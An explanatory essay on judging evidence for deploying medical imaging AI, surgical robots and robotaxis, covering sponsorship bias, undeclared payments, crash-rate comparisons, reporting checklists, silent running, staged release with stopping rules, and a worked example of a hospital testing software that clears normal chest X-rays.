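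Publication bias arises when favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones. Suppose the software and the radiologists have the same true AUC, and the difference measured in a study has a standard error of 0.02. If the company runs five such studies and publishes only the one most favourable to the software, the published study will show the software ahead by about 0.023 on average.

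The effect of funding on a study's results is hard to measure because evidence is missing. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a review of a device that treats wounds with suction, reports that one manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials. The reviewers could not say how this had affected the results. Evidence is also missing for AI products, because regulators don't require companies to publish the studies they submit for approval.

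### What the medical evidence shows

The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. The review combined papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, it included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

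| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

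A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

The reviewers couldn't explain the difference with the usual checks of study quality. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients, following them up or reporting all their planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding. But these checks mostly cover how well researchers carried out a study, so they could easily miss a weak comparator or a question chosen to suit the sponsor.

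Sponsored trials could succeed more often even if nobody influenced them, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when they expect the product to work. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but comparing sponsored studies with others can't establish that sponsorship is the cause. Better products wouldn't explain, though, why the conclusions of sponsored studies agree less often with their own results.

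There is less evidence on devices than on drugs. The review found no difference between devices and drugs in how sponsorship related to conclusions, but only four papers allowed that comparison.

Partial sponsorship may matter less than full sponsorship. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for typical trials, because successful trials attract more citations.

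### Who pays for studies of imaging software

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products. Of the 458 studies that described their funding, the product's manufacturer sponsored 78 (17%). Almost half of all the studies (269) had authors with a direct relationship with the manufacturer, such as a job, shares or payments.

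In the review, the researchers tested whether sponsorship affected the reporting of results by sex, age or race, but not whether sponsored studies reported higher accuracy. They found no sign of an effect on reporting (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.92). Only 77 of the 545 studies gave both the make-up of these groups and the product's results for them. This omission can hide a serious weakness. The researchers calculated that a product with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 66% in women if women were 47% of the patients.

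A funding statement alone is a poor guide to a study's independence. In a supplement, Walston and colleagues list 55 of the 77 studies as having no sponsorship from the manufacturer, but in 27 of those 55, at least one author had ties to the manufacturer.

### The tuberculosis software review

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays scored much higher in development studies, which mainly describe how to build a program, than in clinical studies, which test a finished one. Harris, Qi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 53 papers in *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* and found a median AUC of 0.88 in the 40 development studies and 0.75 in the 13 clinical ones.

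Developers wrote or funded all 40 development studies and nine of the 13 clinical studies, so funding alone can't explain the gap between the two sets of studies.

Of the 33 development studies that reported accuracy, 29 had a high risk of bias because they used a person's reading of the X-ray as the reference standard, while most of the clinical studies used laboratory tests for tuberculosis. In 32 of the 40 development studies, the researchers either tested the program on the database they had used to train it or didn't say whether they had.

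The clinical and development studies also tested different software. Every clinical study tested a version of one product, CAD4TB, that didn't use deep learning. Seven development studies used deep learning, and studies with that method had a median AUC of 0.91.

Harris and colleagues also blame thresholds that researchers chose after seeing the results. Choosing a threshold this way can inflate sensitivity and specificity, but it can't explain a gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

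### Payments to surgeons who study robots

Robot manufacturers give doctors far more money for other purposes than for research. Noyes, Myneni and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in industry payments and volume and distribution of robot-assisted surgeries* that manufacturers paid American doctors and teaching hospitals $236 million between 2015 and 2020. Two thirds was for education and training, a fifth was for food and travel, and about 1.4% was for research. US law requires companies to report these payments to a public database, so researchers can compare the payments with what authors declare.

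*Assessment of conflicts of interest in robotic surgical studies* (2017) examined 458 papers published in 2015. In 240 of them (52%), at least one author had received an undeclared payment, and 183 of those papers stated that there was no conflict of interest. Papers with undeclared payments from Intuitive were more likely to recommend robotic surgery than papers that declared their funding (odds ratio 4.29, 95% confidence interval 2.55 to 7.21). If half of the papers that declared their funding recommended it, about 81% of those with undeclared payments would. Both groups had received money, so the comparison provides little evidence about how paid authors differ from unpaid ones.

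Later studies disagree about how common undeclared payments are:

- Jafar, Usama and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Conflicts of Interest in Studies Related to Robotics*, found accurate statements in only 13.6% of 314 papers on abdominal surgery. Authors may have forgotten some small payments, such as meals, but 18% of those who received $100,000 or more also failed to declare it.
- *The impact of disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2023) examined 37 papers that compared robotic with keyhole gallbladder removal. Of the 31 with a disclosure statement, 26 matched the database. Authors who found the robot at least as good received more money on average than those who found it worse.

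Payments may also result from favourable opinions instead of causing them. In *Robotics, money and research*, Parker, Nguyen-Lee and colleagues (2024) studied papers on robotic weight-loss surgery (52 of them, according to OR Manager, 2025). People who wrote favourable papers had received more from Intuitive, and their payments were more likely to rise the following year. Parker and colleagues conclude that the payments influenced the literature. But a company looking for people to teach its courses would naturally choose surgeons who already like the robot, and this would produce much the same pattern.

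*Papers about robotic surgery outcomes may be swayed by payments* (2018), by the surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, describes a study of the 20 surgeons who received the most money from Intuitive in 2015. Twelve of them had published 37 papers on the robot, of which 27 were strongly favourable and one was negative. Intuitive had sponsored six of the papers, and all six were positive. These figures are weak evidence that the money influenced the papers, because six picked at random from the 37 would all be favourable about 13% of the time, and the study had no comparison group of unpaid surgeons. A more basic problem is that 16 of the 37 papers didn't compare the robot with anything, so they couldn't have shown that it was better, whoever paid for them.

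Payments are also associated with how often surgeons use the robot. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) followed 20,313 American surgeons. After a first payment from Intuitive, the robot's share of their operations rose from 0.8% to 11.6%. Among surgeons who were never paid, it rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. However, the data didn't show which hospitals owned a robot. A hospital that buys one has to get its surgeons trained, often at Intuitive's expense, and they then start using it, so robot use could have risen after a payment even if the payment persuaded no one.

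The evidence that payments affect what doctors say in public is weaker. *Industry Payments and Sentiments Toward Robotic Surgery Among US Physicians* (Loh, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed social media posts by 268 doctors and found similar attitudes among those who had received payments and those who hadn't. Only the quarter who were paid the most became more positive afterwards.

### When only the company has the data

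Outsiders can test imaging software without the manufacturer's records by running it on their own scans, as the Sheffield researchers did with seven products. Hospitals also keep their own records of operations. But independent researchers can't drive a robotaxi company's fleet for 50 million miles, so they depend on the company for the mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo chooses to publish its driverless miles.

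Voluntary publication can mislead in the same way as publication bias. Suppose five companies run robotaxis, two with lower crash rates than human drivers and three with higher ones. If only the first two publish their mileage, every available crash rate will be lower than the human rate. There is no evidence that Waymo's competitors are hiding poor records, but without their mileage nobody can rule it out.

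Tesla has blacked out descriptions in its crash reports, and it has also compared its own airbag crashes with other drivers' tow-away crashes. These are separate faults, and correcting one wouldn't correct the other. The redactions hide what happened in particular crashes, while the unfair comparison leads to a wrong conclusion from the evidence Tesla does use.

A redacted report isn't evidence that the crash was serious or that the company was at fault. Tesla's early redactions probably made its robotaxi fleet look worse than it was, since many of the crashes turned out to be minor.

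### Does a sponsor's money make a result false?

Sponsorship is weak evidence that a particular result is wrong. Even if bias explained all of Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27, only about 21% of favourable sponsored results (1 − 1/1.27) would not have been favourable in an independent study. A reader who rejected every favourable sponsored result would mostly be rejecting results that independent researchers would also have found.

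Waymo and Tesla have the same motive to look safe. When outsiders checked their claims, IIHS broadly confirmed Waymo's figure for injury crashes, but most of the advantage Tesla claimed was not confirmed.

Researchers without a corporate sponsor can still have interests, such as a reputation or an invention to promote. One of the boldest claims for the intestine-sewing robot came from the hospital group where its inventors worked. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting trials, stresses that a conflict of interest implies a risk of influence, not wrongdoing.

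### When a company's study deserves trust

Rejecting company studies would leave very little evidence in some fields. Noyes and colleagues point out that research on devices is extremely expensive and would be almost impossible without companies' money. Only four of the 13 clinical studies of tuberculosis software had no developer as an author or funder. A company's study deserves much more trust if it meets three conditions.

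The first is open data, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation with different choices. For imaging software, this could be a table with the software's score and the correct diagnosis for each case. Anyone could then calculate the AUC or try another threshold without the company having to release patients' scans. For a robotaxi fleet, it would be every crash report plus the mileage by month and area. Such openness is rare even in prominent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* lists only five of its 409 trials as having data available to others.

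The second condition is that the company fix and publish the comparator, main outcome, threshold and stopping date before anyone sees the results. Registering every study at the start also makes it harder to hide unfavourable ones. Only five of the 13 clinical tuberculosis studies, and one of the 33 development studies that measured accuracy, set their threshold beforehand. But a published plan is useful only if somebody compares it with the final paper. Most of the 409 trials had a full protocol available, and those trials favoured the sponsor about as often as the rest (90% compared with 84%, a difference that could be due to chance).

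The third is replication by people whom the company doesn't pay, on cases it didn't choose. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) did this for three products. It used X-rays from people screened before migration and checked the software against laboratory tests and radiologists' readings. Walston and colleagues recorded no sponsorship by the manufacturers and no ties between the researchers and the manufacturers. But about 30% of the 2,812 people in the study had tuberculosis, so even this independent test used a set enriched with tuberculosis cases.

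## What evidence should a deployment decision rest on?

A hospital or city deciding whether to use a machine needs to know how it will perform with local patients or on local streets, what its worst failures are, who will suffer them, and what will happen if it isn't used. A company's study can be open, planned in advance and confirmed by outsiders and still leave these questions unanswered, because it shows only that the machine did better than people on average, with the patients or on the streets in the test.

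An average can improve while some people become worse off. Suppose cars in a city injure 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Robotaxis replace them, and the numbers change to 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries have fallen by 30%, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in a robotaxi, now suffer 50% more of them. (Waymo's figures show no such shift.)

A deployment decision depends just as much on the care patients would get without the system. Software that misses 10% of pneumonias could be a big improvement for a remote clinic where X-rays wait two weeks for a radiologist. In a hospital whose radiologists miss 5% and report within the hour, replacing them with the same software would harm patients.

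### A checklist for crash comparisons

The *RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. It came out of a two-day meeting in January 2024, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). The group behind it included insurers, academics, and staff of Waymo and Cruise, companies that the checklist would be used to judge.

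The most important recommendation is to match both the crashes and the miles being compared. This rules out counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless fleets, a common mistake that makes an equally safe fleet look about 80% more dangerous. It also rules out Tesla's comparison of airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

Several other recommendations would have caught errors in the driving claims:

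- **Lean against the machine.** If a bias remains, researchers should show the result under different assumptions or choose the one that makes the driverless car look worse.
- **Prefer outcomes that anyone can measure directly, and check them for bias.** Towing is a poor choice, because a light crash can damage a driverless car's sensors and leave it needing a tow truck when an ordinary car could drive away.
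- **Don't assume that fewer minor crashes means fewer deaths.** The two kinds of crash can have different causes.
- **Give crashes per mile, not miles per crash.** Suppose a fleet drives equal distances in two cities and has one crash per million miles in the first and one per 5 million in the second. Averaging those gives 3 million miles per crash, but the true figure is 1.7 million.

Nobody seems to have audited how many studies follow RAVE. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a Waymo paper from December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues complain that researchers still compare local fleets with national averages. They also criticise Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation because its human rate counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Work has begun on an international standard that RAVE helped to inspire.

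### Checklists for medical AI

Medicine has separate checklists for different stages of testing. The newest, STARD-AI, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It extends an older checklist, STARD, under which researchers should already state whether they chose their threshold in advance. That information would have helped readers of the tuberculosis studies.

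DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which software affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It places these studies between tests on stored data and large trials, much as the IDEAL framework does for new operations. Researchers should report how often staff used the software, when and why they disagreed with it, what errors it made, and any changes to it during the study. Such records could have shown whether the Moscow radiologists had seen the software's flags on the 12 brain haemorrhages they missed.

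CONSORT-AI is a guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI systems. It adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Under these items, researchers should state the software's version, what they did with images it couldn't process, how its output affected decisions, and what they learned from its errors.

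Researchers follow the easy items on reporting checklists but often skip those a buyer most needs. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI checklist, but only 20% of trials stated the software's version and 31% gave access to the full protocol. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did a similar check on trials of newer systems, nearly all based on large language models.

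| Share of reports that met the item | 65 trials of medical AI (Martindale and colleagues) | 74 reports on generative AI (Ko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the software | 20% | 23% |
| How researchers handled poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Whether others can get the software or code | 42% | 42% |

Ko and colleagues gave credit for an item only if a report answered every question under it, while Martindale and colleagues also counted items that didn't apply, so the lower figures in the last column don't prove that reporting has become worse.

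There is less evidence about DECIDE-AI. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 early studies of glaucoma software met 30% of the checklist's AI-specific items and 85% of its general ones. About half of the studies appeared before the checklist did, so these figures are more a baseline than a test of whether researchers follow it.

Even perfect reporting doesn't make a study good. A trial can meet every item and still compare the software with the wrong people.

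### Fixing the plan and handing over the data

Registering the protocol in advance stops a company from changing its plan later and gives outsiders time to object to a comparator that doesn't match the deployment decision, such as a single radiologist when the hospital uses two.

For driverless cars, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend publishing the human benchmark before the fleet has driven far, along with an estimate of when the fleet's results should become statistically significant. They point out that the temptation to pick favourable results grows as data accumulate. An analyst can split a large fleet's record by city, crash type and severity. With 20 independent comparisons and no real difference in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

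An independent party should hold the data so that the company can't leave out unfavourable cases. In PARTS, for example, a partnership between the US government and carmakers with nearly 70% of the American market, the non-profit MITRE acts as an intermediary so that rivals can pool their data without revealing trade secrets to each other. PARTS reports results on driver-assistance features for the fleet as a whole, but a regulator deciding whether to admit one company's robotaxis would need results for that company. In medicine, an independent laboratory could keep a set of scans with their correct diagnoses and test each company's software on them without showing the company the cases.

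### Running silently beside people

In silent running, or "shadow mode", the software processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that, unlike testing on archived cases, this exposes the software to the hospital's real mix of patients, machines and working habits. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British researchers ran chest X-ray software this way and used what they learned to choose its settings and prepare the required safety documents.

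Accuracy is only one thing to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes a silent phase for software that recommends heart drugs, also lists delays, missing data, results by subgroup, and how often patients fall outside the group the software was built for. A test on archived scans could show that a program is 95% accurate, but not that it fails to receive one scan in ten in practice.

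Silent running can't show how doctors would respond to the software's answers. It also misses errors that the software and the doctor share. If both call an X-ray normal, nobody investigates, so to find such errors the hospital has to re-read a sample or wait to see who becomes ill. Patients' later records can also mislead. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested software that looked for kidney obstruction, and counted a child as having it if surgeons operated, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeons' judgement and the family's wishes.

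The method is weaker still for driving. Software can calculate what it would have done while a person drives, but other road users react only to what the person does. After a second or two, the situation the software would have faced differs from the one the person is in.

Hospitals have little guidance on how to do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in use, cites a survey of silent trials that found no formal standard for them and big differences in how researchers run and report them.

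### Staged release and repeated looks

A staged release starts with few cases, easy conditions and close supervision. The operator expands it only after a fixed number of cases without too many failures, and decides beforehand what would trigger a pause and who can order one. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, so a first stage of that size can reveal only gross faults.

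Operators want to check results as they come in, but each check adds to the chance of a false result, as it does when a company can choose when to stop its study. Someone who tests a system every day without adjusting for the repeated tests will eventually find it "significantly" worse than people, even if it performs just as well.

Statisticians solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, to keep the total chance of a false result at 5%. The table gives the p-value required at each of five evenly spaced looks under two standard methods.

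| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early. With O'Brien–Fleming, a study stops at the first interim analysis only if the difference is overwhelming, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one. O'Brien–Fleming suits claims of superiority because early results are often exaggerated. Less evidence should be needed to stop for signs of harm, because pausing a good machine for a month usually does less harm than running a dangerous one.

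### Subgroups and monitoring after release

A hospital should choose in advance which groups of patients to report separately, including those likely to suffer the worst failures. Separate reporting requires more cases. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error, and showing it separately for men and women takes 3,000 for each. If a group is too small for that, people can keep doing the work for that group until there is more evidence.

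Monitoring has to continue after release because performance can decline even if the software stays the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or an epidemic changes which patients come in. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify how often to check, how bad a result should be before someone acts, or who is responsible. In one of the reviews it covers, 84% of the implementation frameworks dealt with planning and only 24% with improvement after release.

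Incident reports alone don't count as this kind of monitoring because, like the federal crash reports on robotaxis, they don't show how often errors happen. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes studies as stronger evidence if they also measure how much the machine was used.

### When the software changes

Evidence about one version of a program applies to the next only as far as someone has shown that the two behave alike. The easiest way to check is to run both on the same stored cases, because experts then need to examine only the cases where the results differ.

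Suppose an old version missed 12 cancers out of 600. The new version finds seven of those 12 but misses three that the old one caught, so it misses eight in all. The two versions agree on 590 of the 600 cancers, so the old detection results carry over fairly well. But if the new version also flags twice as many healthy people, radiologists may start ignoring it, and the old evidence about how they use the software no longer applies. A change that large requires another period of silent running and a new staged release.

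None of this is possible if nobody knows which version was in the trial. For most of the trials in the CONSORT-AI reviews, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

A developer of self-driving cars can replay recorded situations with new software, but it has to simulate how other people would have reacted. It must therefore monitor crashes promptly after an update, and the all-time crash rate changes too slowly to be useful for this. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes. After 10 million miles, the all-time rate would have risen by only about 4%, from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. But there would have been about 13 crashes in those 10 million miles instead of the usual 7, and a count that high would occur only about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed.

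Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues discuss several ways to divide a fleet's record, such as by software version, by fixed amounts of mileage, or in a rolling window of recent driving. They recommend choosing the methods before the analysis and publishing results from more than one. The human benchmark also has to change when the cars move to different areas. They describe a study of a San Francisco fleet that began in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove in busier areas, where the rate was over 30% above that average. Without an adjusted benchmark, the new software would have looked worse just because it drove where crashes were more common.

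### Testing people and AI together

Most tests of AI compare its performance with people's, even when the two are meant to work together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this steers developers towards replacing people. It calls for researchers to concentrate on how well people and AI perform as a team.

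The argument is partly about jobs and human control, and partly about accuracy. Software that scores higher alone can make a team worse if people can't predict when it will be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest an experiment on programming tasks with four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. A hospital could use the same design for scans to learn whether the software and the radiologist each improve the results. It might find that the radiologist lowers accuracy, because people sometimes overrule a machine that is right.

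Tests with people are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and propose three tiers of testing: quick tests of the AI alone for screening, tests with simulated users during development, and tests with real people for systems close to deployment.

The case for testing people and machines together is weakest for autonomous systems. A driverless taxi has no driver to catch the software's mistakes, so the decision should rest on the car's own record. Kulveit and colleagues agree that self-driving cars need thorough testing on their own, but add that remote staff and other drivers still affect the result. Tests should therefore cover whatever arrangement will actually operate. If software clears some X-rays without a radiologist, the software should be tested alone on those, but the X-rays it passes on require a test of the radiologists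 who will read them.

### A hospital that wants to clear normal X-rays

An invented example shows how these practices fit together. A hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which about 12,000 (30%) are completely normal. Another 4,000 (10%) show something that should soon change the patient's treatment, such as a collapsed lung or a possible tumour, and the rest show old or minor changes. A company offers software that would report half of the normal X-rays (6,000 a year) by itself.

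These proportions are realistic. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, 29% of X-rays were normal and AI could pick out half of them, which would cut the reporting work by 15%. But each hospital has to count its own cases, because the share of normal X-rays depends on which patients it examines. In routine check-ups of apparently healthy people, only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

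The company says its software outperforms radiologists, based on its study of 300 stored X-rays with important findings. Radiologists had missed six and the software missed none, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). By the rule of three, though, the software could still miss up to 1% of important findings, which would be 40 a year at this hospital.

The hospital's doctors and patient representatives agree to accept at most one missed important finding per 1,000 cleared X-rays, or six a year. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found 35 relevant misses in 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported, or 1.4 per 1,000. The hospital's limit is stricter because the cleared X-rays should be the easy ones.

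The hospital needs enough cases to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below the limit, and to give a good product, with a true miss rate of 0.2 per 1,000, a fair chance of passing.

| Misses allowed | Cleared X-rays needed | Chance that a good product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

It chooses the last row. Since the software clears 15% of X-rays, the test needs 42,000 X-rays, slightly more than a year's worth.

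**The stages.** The hospital publishes this plan before it begins:

1. The software reads 42,000 consecutive stored X-rays, old enough for the hospital to know what happened to the patients over the following year. Two specialists read all the cleared ones without seeing the original reports. The software passes if it has missed no more than two important findings.
2. It runs silently for three months, on about 10,000 new X-rays. This is too few to measure the miss rate again, but enough to reveal lost images, delays and trouble with particular X-ray machines.
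3. It begins issuing reports. For the first 3,000, a radiologist re-reads each X-ray within a working day, so a miss delays treatment by a day at most.
4. The hospital releases it fully, and radiologists re-read a random fifth of the cleared X-rays.

In stage 3, the hospital pauses the software at the third miss. Over 3,000 X-rays, a good product has a 2% chance of being paused, and a bad one, with two misses per 1,000, has a 94% chance. Checking the count every day doesn't change these figures, because the limit applies to the whole stage.

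A more obvious rule would be to check every month and pause whenever the miss rate so far is above one per 1,000. It would stop the good product about 11% of the time, mostly because a single miss among the first 500 X-rays would exceed the limit. It would catch the bad product no more often, though usually sooner.

**Subgroups.** If only 630 of the 6,300 X-rays cleared in stage 1 come from people over 80, and none of those 630 is a miss, the true miss rate for that group could still be almost five per 1,000. Radiologists should therefore keep reading X-rays from people over 80 until the hospital has more evidence.

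**Monitoring.** Re-reading a fifth of the cleared X-rays covers 1,200 a year, which is too few to detect a small rise in misses. Tracking the share of X-rays that the software clears can reveal a change sooner. In a typical month it should clear about 500 of 3,333, give or take 40. If it clears 600, something has changed, and the hospital should find the cause before anyone is harmed.

Suppose the software misses two important findings in stage 1, and the original radiologists had missed one in the same 6,300 X-rays. The software passes, but it would cause about one extra missed finding a year. If a normal X-ray takes a minute to read, the software saves 100 hours, or 80 after subtracting the time spent re-reading. Radiologists miss about 47 important findings a year in the other 34,000 X-rays, at a rate of 1.4 per 1,000. Patients benefit overall if radiologists use the saved time to avoid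 two of those misses, but are worse off if managers cut posts instead.

The hospital should also consider having AI compare X-rays with radiologists' finished reports and point out possible misses, as in the double-reading study. At the study's rate, this would find about 56 missed findings a year in this hospital, but someone would have to check about 8,400 disagreements. Those checks would take more time than clearing normal X-rays saves, but this use of AI would probably help patients much more.

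### Does caution cost lives?

The plan for this hospital would take most of a year after the test on stored X-rays. If the machine is better, strict standards can harm people during the wait. In the MASAI trial, for example, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A country that screens a million women a year and waited three years for interval cancer data would have gone without about 4,200 such detections, though some of those cancers would never have caused harm.

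The best-known version of this argument concerns driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares introducing the cars when they are slightly safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They ran the model for 500 possible futures, varying how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future, and in the short run in most of them.

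| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved after the years when the cars are only slightly safer. If adoption rises in a straight line, fewer than a tenth are saved before 2035. Selling the cars early saves more lives mainly because more of them are on the road once they are nearly perfect. The result therefore depends on whether early sales speed up both the cars' improvement and their wide adoption. Waymo has improved its cars without selling any to the public, which weakens the assumption that cars need mass sales to become safer.

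Kalra and Groves also acknowledge that one bad crash could turn the public against the technology and delay it for years. Kalra therefore thinks the right time is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (At the time, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says that this had no influence on the work.)

A more basic problem is that the model takes the cars' safety as known, so it doesn't address how sure a regulator should be that a car is safe enough. Kalra and Groves recognise that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Detecting a true 10% reduction in deaths takes about 69 billion miles, a year's driving for nearly 6 million cars, so a regulator who wanted proof of that advantage before allowing sales could never get it.

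Even so, being slightly wrong would do limited harm at first. Suppose regulators admit a car they believe is 10% safer but is really 10% more dangerous, and it grows to a tenth of all driving over five years. At 40,000 road deaths a year, this would cause about 1,000 extra deaths. That is serious, but tiny compared with the difference of half a million lives between the two futures, and monitoring injury crashes could reveal the problem long before deaths did. This is a good argument for releasing early and in stages, as long as somebody is able and willing to stop the release.

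The argument is much weaker when harm takes years to appear, as it did after minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer. No stopping rule based on blood loss or length of stay would have detected the extra deaths, so in such cases it is better to wait for the trial.
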